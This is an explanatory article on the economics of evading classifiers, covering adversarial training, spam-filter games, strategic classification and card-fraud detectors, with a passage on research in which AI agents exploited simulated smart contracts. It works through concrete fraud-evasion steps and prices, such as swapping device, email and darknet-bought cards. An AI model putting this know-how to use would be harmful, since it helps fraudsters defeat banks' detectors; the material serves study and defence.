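# The utility of an adversarial attack, and why defences that value every attack equally can fail

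## Gain, cost and utility of an attack on a classifier

The utility of an adversarial attack is what an attacker gains by getting an altered input past a classifier, minus what the alteration costs. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or fraudulent and honest payments. Most classifiers now learn to do this from labelled examples. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that a trained classifier gives it the label the attacker wants. The altered input is called an adversarial example.

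NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, dates the demonstration of such attacks on spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two teams independently found an effective way to generate adversarial examples by computing how the classifier's output responds to small changes in the input, then changing the input in the most damaging direction. Much of the research since then has been on images. In the best-known demonstration, a classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after changes too small for anyone to notice.

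Attackers outside the laboratory often use cruder means. In one case collected by NIST, a New Jersey man, according to federal prosecutors, wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face recognition of ID.me, an identity-checking service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. The price of the wigs hardly matters beside that sum, but it might have mattered if he had stood to gain only the price of a cinema ticket.

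A classifier's security depends on the attacker it faces, so researchers specify a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, can do and knows. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows the whole system, a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. The domain also limits what an attacker can do. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for fraud detectors, notes that every field in a payment record has an operational meaning. A numerically valid change may therefore describe a payment that nobody could make. Threat models usually state the attacker's goal as a type of outcome, such as a wrong label, without stating how much the attacker would gain from it.

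### The standard attack and the standard defence

Work on images supplied the usual way of posing the attacker's problem:

maximise ℓ(f(x′), y) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, x′ the altered input and f(x′) the classifier's output. The loss ℓ grows as the output moves away from the correct label. The double bars denote distance, such as the largest change to any one pixel, and ε is the greatest distance the attacker may move the input. The attacker makes the classifier as wrong as possible within that limit. With pictures, a small ε keeps the change invisible.

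The defender's counterpart is adversarial training: training the classifier on inputs altered to fool it, so that it learns to classify them correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it what is now the standard form, with one problem nested inside another:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

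The classifier's parameters are θ, the change to the input is δ, and S is the set of permitted changes, such as all those no larger than ε. The inner maximisation is the attack, which Mądry and colleagues carry out by projected gradient descent. They find the small step that would raise the loss fastest, take it, return to the nearest permitted point if the step has left S, and repeat. The outer minimisation then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered inputs. The attack then has to start again, because the worst change may be different for the new θ. The inner search is not guaranteed to find the true maximum. As evidence that it comes close, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly.

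This scheme weighs every input equally for three reasons. The set S has the same size around each input. The loss depends only on the output and the correct label, so two equally confident errors count equally even if one does a thousand times more damage. And the average gives each example drawn from the data the same weight. Inputs with a high loss do affect the parameters more during training, but a high loss only means that the classifier is badly wrong about an input.

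Valuing every attack equally is a sensible simplification for pictures. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso remark in their conference slides for *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2023) that one panda is worth about as much to the attacker as another. The assumption matters when errors differ in value. A defence is uniform if it assumes the same attack budget, or the same harm from an error, for every input.

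Protecting everything heavily makes a classifier less accurate. NIST counts adversarial training among the most promising mitigations but notes an inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy. As an extreme case for comparison, Kireev and colleagues use a classifier that ignores every feature the attacker can change. No attacker of the assumed kind can evade it, but it loses any information those features carry about honest customers. Short of that extreme, the defender has limited protection to allocate and must decide, knowingly or not, where to put it.

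### From distance to money

Distance is a poor measure of changes to a payment record. Kireev and colleagues argue that it hardly matters whether a change is imperceptible, such as raising the amount from $200 to $201 or switching the device from an Android phone to an iPhone. No human looks at the record the way one looks at a photograph, and a fraudster who gets a conspicuous change past the detector has still succeeded. Expense does limit the fraudster, so they replace the distance with an attack cost, c(x, x′), which is what the attacker spends to turn x into x′. The cost is zero only if nothing changes, and it need not be symmetric, because raising a feature's value may cost more than lowering it. In their experiments, the total cost is the sum of the costs of the separate changes.

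The gain, g(x), is what the attacker receives if the altered input gets through. The utility of the attack is the difference:

u = g(x) − c(x, x′)

In an invented example, a thief wants to make three fraudulent payments, of $15, $200 and $2,000, and keeps the full amount of any that goes through. The bank's detector, which has no defence against evasion, flags all three, but it passes each one if the thief changes the device and the email address. The two changes together cost $0.30 per payment. Kireev and colleagues assumed this price in their payment experiments, along with $20 for a new card. The utilities are $14.70, $199.70 and $1,999.70, a total of $2,214.10, and about nine tenths of that comes from the largest payment.

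Two kinds of attacker now come apart. A cost-bounded attacker will spend up to the same budget ε on every input:

find x′ that the classifier mislabels, with c(x, x′) ≤ ε

This is the image attacker again with dollars in place of pixels, and it inherits the equal treatment of inputs. An attacker with ε = $25 would pay $20 to steal $15, and would also give up on a $2,000 payment because evasion cost $26. Neither is a plausible way to run a fraud. A utility-bounded attacker attacks only if the utility reaches a margin τ, the smallest profit worth the trouble:

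find x′ that the classifier mislabels, with g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

Suppose the attacker cannot change the gain, so that a $2,000 payment remains a $2,000 payment whatever device it comes from. Then g(x′) = g(x), and the condition rearranges in two lines:

g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ

The utility-bounded attacker is thus a cost-bounded attacker whose budget varies from input to input. If the thief's margin is zero, the budgets are $15, $200 and $2,000. If the thief wants at least $50 from each attack, the budgets for the two larger payments are $150 and $1,950, and the thief leaves the smallest alone because even a free change would earn only $15. Attackers in earlier work, including *Strategic Classification* (2015), also compared gain with cost, but the gain was the same for all inputs, so the budget was too. *Strategic Classification* fixes the value of turning a rejection into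 an acceptance at 2.

The bound g(x) − τ is the most the attacker would spend on a change. Any change that costs less satisfies the condition, but because the gain is fixed, every dollar saved is a dollar of profit, so an attacker who wants profit chooses the cheapest change that works. For example, the thief would pay up to $2,000 to get the largest payment past the undefended detector, but only has to pay thirty cents.

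*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) treats this as a shortest-path problem. Each point is a combination of a website's features, each link between points is a permitted change, and the link's length is the cost of that change to the attacker. The lowest-cost evasion is the shortest path from a page that the detector flags to one that it passes. An attacker with few tries may miss that path and use a more costly one. Kireev and colleagues found that even a greedy search, which takes the best-looking step each time, usually did well. Across their models, the median attack had the minimum possible cost and the average attack cost 1.8 times the minimum, though a few cost over a hundred times the minimum.

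Real attackers also seem to limit their effort. NIST reports a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among about 4,600 inputs that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, which did not require the optimisation methods found in the research literature.

### A defence that passes its own test

The bank's engineers now assume an attacker who will spend up to ε = $10 on any payment, and they successfully train the detector to resist that attacker. Changing the device and the email address no longer gets a payment through. The thief also has to buy a new card, so evasion costs $20.30.

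The engineers test the new detector with the same budget. The attack's success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs that it turns into errors, was 100% at ε = $10 before the defence and is 0% after it. Nobody can evade the new detector for $10, but the thief was never limited to spending $10.

| Payment | Utility before the defence (cost $0.30) | Utility after the defence (cost $20.30) | Worth attacking afterwards? |
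|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $14.70 | −$5.30 | No |
| $200 | $199.70 | $179.70 | Yes |
| $2,000 | $1,999.70 | $1,979.70 | Yes |
| Total profit | $2,214.10 | $2,159.40 | |
| Profit per attack made | $738.03 | $1,079.70 | |

The defence stops only the $15 payment, which least needed protection. The thief still makes the other two, paying the extra $20 on each, and total profit falls by $54.70, or about 2.5%.

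To train against the utility-bounded attacker, Kireev and colleagues keep the nested problem but replace the single ε with g(x) − τ, or with zero where that is negative, so that the defence concentrates on inputs with a high gain. This small change to the formula has a drastic effect in the example. A thief can replace the device, email address and card for $20.30 and has nothing further to buy, so a detector that resists an attacker with a budget of $1,950 must classify the $2,000 payment using only features the thief cannot alter. Experiments are needed to show whether this is possible or whether it ruins the detector's accuracy on large honest payments.

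In the bottom row of the table, profit per attack made rises from $738.03 to $1,079.70 because the least profitable attack dropped out. Kireev and colleagues propose average utility as the metric for a utility-bounded attacker, and keep the success rate for a cost-bounded one. They average only over successful attacks, so the metric can rise even when the attacker's total profit falls, which can mislead anyone measuring a defence. Total profit avoids this problem, as does profit divided by the number of inputs under test, which falls from $738.03 to $719.80 over all three payments.

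Researchers who study attacks on software have met the same difficulty with success rates. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project of the AI company Anthropic and the research programme MATS, had AI agents attack simulated smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The agents exploited bugs rather than evading a classifier, but the gains can be counted in the same way. On one contract, the model GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, which would each count as one success in a success rate. Two of the nineteen flaws that the agents exploited in the most recent contracts accounted for 92% of the money, so an agent could have found most of the flaws and taken very little. Xiao and colleagues concede that total revenue is also an imperfect measure, because it depends heavily on a few outliers. *CyberChainBench* (2026), a later test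 of the same kind, reports both a best score of 43.7% on exploitation and the $57.4 million that the top agent took over 200 cases.

### When the attack may fail

So far the thief has known that the altered payment would pass. Kireev and colleagues justify this by letting the attacker query the classifier first and discard whatever fails. Many real attackers get no free rehearsal. If the attack succeeds with probability p, and the attacker pays the cost either way, the expected utility is

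p·g(x) − c(x, x′)

which is positive only when p exceeds c/g. That ratio is the break-even probability. With evasion at $20.30, a $200 payment is worth trying if it gets through slightly more than one time in ten (10.15%), and a $2,000 payment if it gets through about one time in a hundred (1.015%). The $15 payment would need a probability of 135%, which is another way of saying that it never pays.

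The condition determines what share of attacks the defender must detect for each input. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), a game-theoretic model of attackers and defenders, shows that attacking becomes unprofitable once the probability of blocking an attack exceeds 1 − c/g. The bank must therefore stop about 90% of attempts at $200 and about 99% of attempts at $2,000. A detector that catches 95% of both makes the smaller fraud unprofitable but leaves the larger one worth an expected $79.70 per attempt.

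In the smart-contract project, the measured return on attacks was very close to break-even. Running the GPT-5 agent against one contract cost $1.22 on average. Out of 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, the agent found two it could exploit, for an average of $1,847 each. At those values, attacks break even if about 0.066% of them succeed, and the observed rate was about 0.070%. Xiao and colleagues put the net profit at $109 per exploit, or less than eight cents per contract tried. With only two successes, the result could easily have been a loss. The researchers expect the cost of each success to fall as models improve and attackers learn to skip hopeless targets.

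An attacker also has to work out which targets are hopeless so as to skip them. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), Herley treats this as a classification problem, in which an attack on a person who will never pay is a false positive. Enough false positives make an otherwise lucrative fraud unprofitable.

A failed attack can also lose the thief more than the money spent on it, because the bank may cancel the card or the police may investigate. Kireev and colleagues suggest reducing the gain by the expected loss from detection. If failure costs an additional L, the expected utility becomes p·g − (1 − p)·L − c and the break-even probability rises to (c + L)/(g + L). If L is $50, the thief must succeed 28% of the time to break even on the $200 payment, up from 10%, but only 3.4% of the time on the $2,000 payment, so a fixed penalty, like a fixed cost of evasion,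 mainly deters small frauds.

### One purse for many attacks

The per-input budget assumes that the thief can finance every profitable attack. If the thief has a fixed sum for all attacks, a profitable attack may still be a bad use of money that could earn more elsewhere. The thief then ranks inputs by return per dollar, (g − c)/c, and attacks them in that order until the money runs out. After the bank's defence, the $2,000 payment returns about $98 per dollar and the $200 payment about $9, so a thief with $25 makes only the large payment.

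Things look different if evasion costs more for large payments. Say the bank raises the cost to $406 for payments of $2,000 and leaves it at $20.30 for payments of $200, and say the thief has $406 and plenty of both. One large payment yields a profit of $1,594. Twenty small ones cost the same and yield $3,594. The large payment is still profitable and still has the higher utility, but the thief with a limited purse prefers the small ones. (The ranking is exact only if the attacker can spend the purse without leftovers. When each attack costs little compared with the purse, the error is small.)

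In an appendix, Kireev and colleagues consider a related attacker who maximises profit under a fixed spending cap on each input. The cap is the same for a $10 payment as for a $1,000 one, and the attacker can't move money from one to the other, as a shared budget would allow. In preliminary experiments, the results barely differed from those for the ordinary cost-bounded attacker.

### The attacker's gain and the defender's loss

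An attacker's gain can differ from the defender's loss, although the example treated them as equal for simplicity. A thief who buys goods with a stolen card and resells them at 40% of the price gains $80 from a $200 payment, while the bank may have to refund the whole $200. *Strategic Classification* gives the two sides different kinds of payoff. The person being classified receives the outcome minus the cost of changing, and the owner of the classifier receives accuracy.

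The attacker's gain helps the defender predict which attacks to expect, since it determines how much an attacker will spend. The defender's loss measures how much a successful attack matters. The two can differ greatly for the same input, as when a vandal causes great damage without making any money. A defence that trains on gain alone will underprotect inputs where the gain is low but the loss is high.

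The attacker's spending also doesn't help the victim unless it prevents an attack. Of the $54.70 that the thief lost because of the bank's defence, $40 went on new cards for payments that still succeeded. If the bank bears the full amount of each fraud, its losses fell from $2,215 to $2,200.

Attackers usually know their costs and potential gains, but the defender has to guess them. Kireev and colleagues observe that the guess need not be exact if it errs on the safe side, because a detector that holds against an attacker with low costs also holds against one with higher costs. Similarly, a defender who works with per-input budgets should overestimate the gain and underestimate the margin, since both errors make the assumed attacker more willing to spend. But each cautious guess enlarges the budget that the training must withstand, which reduces accuracy.

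## Spam filters, where every message is worth the same

Researchers were comparing an attacker's gain with the cost of the attack well before most of the work on images. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled email spam as a game between a spammer, who incurs a cost to disguise messages, and a defender, who then adjusts the filter to the disguises. Spammers at the time were adding innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation, and filter operators had to rebuild their filters by hand after each new trick. Dalvi and colleagues wanted to compute the spammer's best move in advance.

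The spammer's expected utility in their game is

U_A = Σ P(x, y) · [ U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x)) ]

The sum runs over every message x and its true class y, weighted by how often the pair occurs. A(x) is the message that the spammer sends in place of x, and C(A(x)) is the filter's verdict on it. The first term in the brackets is what the spammer receives for that verdict. The second, W, is the attack cost, which adds up the costs of the separate changes:

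W(x, x′) = Σ Wᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

The spammer alters only spam. The gain from a successful disguise, ΔU_A, is how much more the spammer receives when a spam message passes the filter than when the filter catches it. For each message that the filter would catch, the spammer finds the cheapest set of changes that gets it through. The spammer makes those changes only if they cost less than ΔU_A, so the model already limits what the spammer will spend on disguising a message. Otherwise, the spammer sends the message unchanged.

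### The cheapest disguise

The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, the usual choice for spam at the time. It compares how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, treats the words as independent, and combines the ratios into the odds that the message is spam. The logarithms of the ratios add, so adding a word to the message raises or lowers its log-odds by a fixed amount.

The threshold for flagging a message depends on how bad each kind of error is. Dalvi and colleagues gave the filter 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for missed spam, and tried −10, −100 and −1,000 for blocking a legitimate message. With −10, flagging a message scores better on average than passing it when 2·P(spam) exceeds 11·P(legitimate), which means the odds of spam are above 5.5 to one (log-odds above about 1.7). A message's gap is the amount by which its log-odds exceed the threshold.

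The legitimate mail in one of their datasets came from a linguistics mailing list, so this example uses linguists' vocabulary. A sales pitch has log-odds of 6.7, and therefore a gap of 5, and its sender can add any of four words that linguists use. The effects of the words are invented, but the penalty of 0.1 per character comes from one of the experiments.

| Word added | Lowers the log-odds by | Cost |
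|---|---|---|
| noun | 1 | 0.4 |
| syntax | 2 | 0.6 |
| abstract | 3 | 0.8 |
| linguistics | 4 | 1.1 |

Dalvi and colleagues write the spammer's problem as an integer program, an optimisation whose variables must be whole numbers. Here each variable is 1 if the spammer adds the word and 0 if not:

minimise 0.4n + 0.6s + 0.8a + 1.1l

subject to n + 2s + 3a + 4l ≥ 5

Even with four words, obvious shortcuts fail to find the combination with the lowest cost. A spammer who always adds the word with the best ratio of effect to cost picks "abstract" and then "linguistics", for a total cost of 1.9. One who starts with the strongest word, "linguistics", and then gets past the filter at the lowest additional cost adds "noun", for a total of 1.5. Checking every combination is easy with four words, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra word.

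Dynamic programming avoids this by solving small versions of the problem and reusing the answers. After rounding the log-odds to whole numbers, let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing them by at least w using only the first i words. Either the spammer leaves out word i or pays for it and has less left to remove:

F(i, w) = min { F(i−1, w), Wᵢ + F(i−1, w − rᵢ) }

where rᵢ is the reduction from word i. Each row of the next table allows one more word, and a dash marks a reduction that the spammer cannot yet reach.

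| Words allowed | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 | w = 4 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| noun | 0.4 | – | – | – | – |
| and syntax | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | – | – |
| and abstract | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| and linguistics | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

For the last cell, using "linguistics" would cost 1.1, plus 0.4 for the remaining reduction of 1. That total of 1.5 is higher than the 1.4 already found without it, so the lowest-cost disguise uses "abstract" and "syntax". The amount of computation grows with the size of the gap and the number of possible changes. Finer rounding makes the answer more exact but slower to compute.

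In the experiments ΔU_A was 20, so this spammer would spend 1.4 on the disguise and make a net gain of 18.6. If the message were worth only 1, the disguise would lose money and the spammer would send the message undisguised.

### How the filter adjusts

The defender can run the same computation. When a message x′ arrives, the adjusted filter no longer uses the probability that a spammer would have written x′. It uses the probability that a spammer would have written anything that the cheapest disguise turns into x′:

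P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x for which A(x) = x′

Suppose that "abstract" and "syntax" each appear in one spam message out of a hundred, independently. Out of 10,000 spam messages that make this pitch, 9,801 contain neither word, 99 contain only "abstract", 99 contain only "syntax" and one contains both. When a message makes the pitch and contains both words, the original filter counts only the one spam message that matches, which puts the odds of spam at 5.5 to one, just low enough for the message to pass. But the spammer would add the missing words to the other 9,999, so the adjusted filter counts all 10,000, and the odds rise to 55,000 to one.

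Finding every possible original is slow when there are many words. Dalvi and colleagues found that counting only the originals one change away worked well. In the example, that leaves 199 of the 10,000, and the odds are still about 1,100 to one.

A spammer who follows the model would never send the pitch undisguised, so the formula gives the undisguised version zero probability of being spam, and the adjusted filter lets it through. This helps legitimate senders whose mail looks like spam, but it also makes the filter depend on the spammer disguising the message.

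### Results on two collections of email

Dalvi and colleagues tested the filters on two collections, Ling-Spam, which has 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam, and Email-Data, which has 642 legitimate messages and 789 spam. The spammer had three methods: adding words at a penalty of 1 per word, adding words at a penalty of 0.1 per character, and replacing words with synonyms from the WordNet database at a penalty of 1 per replacement. With a gain of 20, the spammer could add or replace up to about 20 words, or add up to about 200 characters, before the penalties exceeded the gain.

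The table gives the errors on Ling-Spam when blocking a legitimate message cost the filter 10.

| Spammer's method | Original filter: spam missed | Original filter: legitimate mail blocked | Adjusted filter: spam missed | Adjusted filter: legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | 2 | – | – |
| Words at 1 each | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Words at 0.1 per character | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
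| Synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

Adding words got every spam message past the original filter. When the cost of adding words depended on length, the filter still caught four messages, because the spammer in the model gains 20 from each success and won't disguise a message if that costs 20 or more. Those four are the only cases in that row where an attack was not worthwhile, since adding words usually cost much less than the gain.

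The adjusted filter brought the number of missed spam messages back to its level before the attack, except in the synonym scenario. It could even do better than the original filter did on undisguised spam. With a penalty of 1,000, the original filter missed 165 undisguised spam messages and blocked one legitimate message, averaging 0.54 points per message. Against a spammer who added words, the adjusted filter missed 164 and averaged 0.89, a higher score mainly because it blocked no legitimate messages.

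On Email-Data, where more than half the mail is spam, the original filter's average score fell below zero under attack. Dalvi and colleagues also continued the game on Ling-Spam, with the spammer and the defender each responding to the other's last move. The adjusted filter kept outscoring an unadjusted one, but neither side reached a stable strategy. Innocent words that the spammer used heavily stopped looking innocent, so the spammer dropped them. They then became innocent again, and the filter's score alternated between two values.

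These are good results for the defence, but the tests used the same spammer that the filter was designed to face, with the same costs, gain and method of choosing disguises.

### One gain for every message

ΔU_A depends on the filter's verdict and on whether the message is spam, but not on which spam message it is. An advertisement for cheap software and a message that installs malware both give the spammer a gain of 20. The defender's penalty for missing spam is also the same for every spam message, at 1, though it differs from the penalty for blocking legitimate mail. Because every spam message brings the same gain, this spammer is in practice a cost-bounded attacker with ε = 20.

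Giving every message the same value is reasonable for a spammer who sends a million copies of one advertisement. When messages differ in value, the adjusted filter can fail on those worth less than it assumes and on those worth more. If the pitch that costs 1.4 to disguise is worth only 1, the spammer sends it undisguised. The filter assumes a gain of 20, so it passes the message because a spammer with that gain would have disguised it. If a message is worth 200, and the filter also scores the sender's address, the spammer can buy a clean address for 25 and make a profit of 175. The filter then treats the address as genuine, because no spammer with a gain of 20 would spend 25 on one.

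The profit function in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010) allows for unequal gains. It can vary with the object that gets through, and it shrinks as the attacker disguises that object. In the paper's opening example, malware on a hijacked computer can avoid detection by sending less spam, but then it earns the attacker less. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton look for an equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing again, so that a defender can judge whether a classifier will still be useful once the attacker has adapted.

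### When the defender's guess is wrong

Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows all of the other's parameters. They admit that this is unlikely in practice but think each side could make a rough guess. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues also assume that each side knows the other's utility function. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues call such assumptions doubtful in security, where attackers try to conceal information.

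Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, tested what happens when the guess is wrong. Their filter simulates many spammers with different gains, costs and beliefs, rather than assuming one set of parameters. It then weights each possible original message by the share of simulated spammers who would have turned it into the message received. The data were 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, described by the presence or absence of 54 words. The spammer could add at most one word. In a similar experiment by Rios Insua and colleagues, adding one word cut a naive Bayes filter's accuracy from 89% to 76%.

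Naveiro and colleagues then varied the spammer's belief about how likely the filter was to catch each message. When that belief was close to the defender's assumption, a filter that allowed for no uncertainty in the assumption did about as well as one that allowed for a little. As the belief moved further away, the first filter lost accuracy, while the second stayed above 89%, or above 87% with a different kind of error. But a filter that allowed for much more uncertainty than there was did worse than the one that allowed for none.

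The experiment supports hedging against the spammer's beliefs, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the defender misjudges the gain. The defender's estimate of the gain was correct on average and almost certain, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and no message in the simulation was worth ten times as much as the others.

*Strategic Classification* provides evidence on how a defence performs when its estimate of attackers' costs is inaccurate. It reports a test on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. The cost function roughly reflected the revenue a spammer loses by changing a review, for instance by removing a link to malware. The method was more accurate than a standard classifier, even when the model had substantial errors and spammers did little to game the classifier.

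### What later work kept

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. Their attacker has one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and learns the rest by sending test messages. The goal is to find the passing message closest to the spammer's ideal sales pitch. The attacker starts with the message that passes and removes its differences from the ideal pitch one at a time, or replaces two differences with one, whenever the result still passes. For filters that add up a weight for each word, and when every change counts equally, Lowd and Meek prove that the final message has at most twice the minimum number of differences from the ideal pitch.

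They tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacker never found a starting point in 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other. In the remaining runs, more than half the disguises came within 17% of the minimum cost, and the worst cost 50% more than the minimum. An attacker who can experiment freely therefore needs less knowledge of the filter than Dalvi and colleagues' assumption suggests.

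But Lowd and Meek kept only the attacker's cost, which rises as the message becomes less persuasive, and left out the gain. Their results therefore show the lowest cost at which a spammer can get through, but not whether the attack is worthwhile. When the attacker could draw on a full dictionary, the median disguise took 23 changes against the naive Bayes filter and 10 against the other. If each change cost 1 and each message were worth 20, as in the earlier game, the typical attack would cost more than it gained against naive Bayes, but less than it gained against the other filter. The search against naive Bayes also took a median of 261,000 test messages. Lowd and Meek do not count these as a cost, but only a spammer who could reuse the disguise many times would accept sending so many.

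Research on images replaced the attack cost with a distance limit and left out the gain. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) write in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that work on defending against small changes developed mostly without close connections to earlier research on spam and malware. They call most of the problems it studied "toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. A person who illegally streams a boxing match, for example, can make obvious changes, such as cropping the picture or filming a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. Gilmer and colleagues note that an earlier classification of attacks let both sides put a separate cost on every label for every input, but for simplicity they count each attack as a success or a failure.

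Research on strategic classification kept the gain as a factor, in a setting where people facing a decision can change their own features at a cost. *Strategic Classification* opens with a school that has noticed that pupils from homes with many books do well. If it admits children on that basis, parents will buy books that nobody reads. Unlike spam, this case involves both deserving and undeserving candidates, all of whom want the same decision. The paper shows that when the cost depends only on how far a person moves up a single scale, an almost optimal classifier is a cutoff on that scale, set high enough to allow for this movement.

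Suppose the school wants families with more than 100 books, and admission is worth the price of 20 books to every family. It sets the cutoff at 120, and the families it wants buy enough books to reach it. This works only because admission is worth the same to everyone. If its value varied, the school could reject a family with 110 books that would pay for at most five more, and admit a family with 70 that would pay for 60 more.

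Later papers relaxed the assumptions about what each side knows. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the owner of the classifier does not know people's costs, which can differ, and has to learn from their repeated responses. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), people do not know the classifier and must estimate it from examples.

Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, let the gain itself vary. Each person has a value r for the favourable decision and chooses new features z to maximise

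r · I(h(z) = 1) − c(z; x)

where I equals 1 if the classifier h accepts z and 0 otherwise. The value can be negative. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some people with paid leave wanted to qualify for a test, while some without it preferred not to, for fear of losing income. If r is 1 for everyone, this is the earlier model of strategic classification. If every input instead wants the wrong label, with the same strength, the result is the image attacker with a fixed distance limit. Sundaram and colleagues also describe a version in which every input wants the wrong label but with its own strength, and say that to their knowledge nobody had studied it.

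Unequal gains can make learning harder. For some kinds of classifier, the number of training examples needed grows without bound. For linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as naive Bayes does, unequal gains don't affect that number if a given change is equally hard for everyone to make. But even when some linear classifier could sort everyone correctly, finding it is NP-hard for arbitrary gains, so no fast method is known and probably none exists. Finding it becomes feasible if everyone who should be rejected gains at least as much from acceptance as anyone who should be accepted. Spam with unequal gains meets this condition if legitimate senders do not alter their mail.

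To use this result, a defender would need to know the gain for every training example, which a spam filter's owner does not. The classifier also still minimises the number of errors, regardless of what each is worth. Papers have continued to assume a single gain in most cases. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) assumes that everyone wants the positive decision and has the same cost function, and describes this as typical of the literature.

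## Card payments, where the gain is the amount charged

The gain from a fraudulent card payment is roughly the amount charged, which the bank has on record, whereas the owner of a spam filter can only guess what a message is worth to its sender. Card payments are therefore a good place to try a defence that sets a separate budget for each input. *FraudBench* cites an industry figure of $33.41 billion for worldwide losses to card fraud in 2024. Even so, *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), which introduces an attack on card-fraud detectors, counts only a handful of earlier works on such attacks.

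Kireev and colleagues compare their approach with eight others for tabular data (records with a fixed set of fields), and only theirs includes the attacker's gain. They tested it on about 600,000 transactions from a 2019 competition on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests. The gain is the transaction amount, which the thief cannot change. The thief can change three other features. Disguising the type of device requires only software, so they price it at $0.10. A new email domain costs $0.20, because registering an address takes time and is hard to automate. A different type of payment card costs $20, about the price of a card on US darknet markets when they wrote.

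With these prices, the thief's total cost can take only eight values, from $0 to $20.30. None of them falls between $0.30 and $20, and this gap explains much of what the experiment found. A thief with $10 can buy exactly the same changes as a thief with $1, and a thief with $30 can buy every change on the list.

In the slides for their talk, Kireev and colleagues use a different price list to show why the amount matters. A thief wants to charge $267 to a Visa card. Switching to a MasterCard costs $20, a new email address $0.50 and a new billing country $14. Together the changes cost $34.50, which leaves a profit of $232.50. On an otherwise identical $28 payment, the thief would lose $6.50 by making the same changes. If the new email address is enough by itself, as it is on another slide, both payments are profitable.

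The experiment used three kinds of detector. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, classified 62% of payments correctly. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was right on 83%, and TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, was right on 77%.

### Searching for a way past the detector

The thief's problem is a search through a graph like the one in the phishing study, with links between payment records that differ in one feature. The full graph can be enormous, so the thief builds it only where needed:

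1. List every record that differs from the current one in a single feature.
2. Discard any whose total cost, counted from the original record, exceeds the budget.
3. Get the detector's fraud score for each of the rest.
4. Move to the record with the largest fall in fraud score per dollar.
5. Stop if the detector passes that record. Otherwise, start again from it.

If v is the current record, t a candidate and f the fraud score, the quantity in the fourth step is

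(f(v) − f(t)) / c(v, t)

In the following example, the prices come from the experiment and the fraud scores are invented. The original payment scores 0.90, the detector flags anything above 0.50, and each feature has only one alternative value.

| Changes so far | New device ($0.10) | New email ($0.20) | New card ($20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (score 0.90) | 0.84, a fall of 0.60 per dollar | 0.70, a fall of 1.00 per dollar | 0.40, a fall of 0.025 per dollar |
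| Email (score 0.70) | 0.58, a fall of 1.20 per dollar | – | 0.30, a fall of 0.020 per dollar |
| Email and device (score 0.58) | – | – | 0.20, a fall of 0.019 per dollar |

The thief changes the email address, then the device, and finally has to buy the card, for a total of $20.30. The card alone would have been enough, so the thief wasted $0.30 on the first two changes. With a budget of $10, the thief would have failed. Under the utility limit with a margin of zero, the thief would succeed if the payment were worth $200 and fail if it were worth $15, even if both payments had the same fraud score.

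The search can also waste much more than thirty cents. A few attacks cost over a hundred times the minimum, which with this price list can happen only if the thief bought a card when a new device or email address would have been enough. That could happen if the thief changed the device first because it looked like the better bargain, and the email address that would have worked with the old device did not work with the new one.

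Such mistakes affected the cost of attacks more than the number that succeeded. Kireev and colleagues tried keeping the best 10 or 100 candidates at each step instead of one. With a $10 budget, the success rate stayed at 45.32%, and the search with 100 candidates took nearly six times as long. The rule for choosing the next step mattered a little more. When they ranked candidates by the new fraud score per dollar, ignoring how far the score had fallen, the success rate with a $10 budget dropped to 42.37%.

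Projected gradient descent, the standard attack on images, succeeded less often than the graph search and found more expensive changes, even when adapted to categories and prices and run for 1,000 steps. Gradients indicate how the score responds to small changes in the input, but a thief can only switch from one email provider to another outright.

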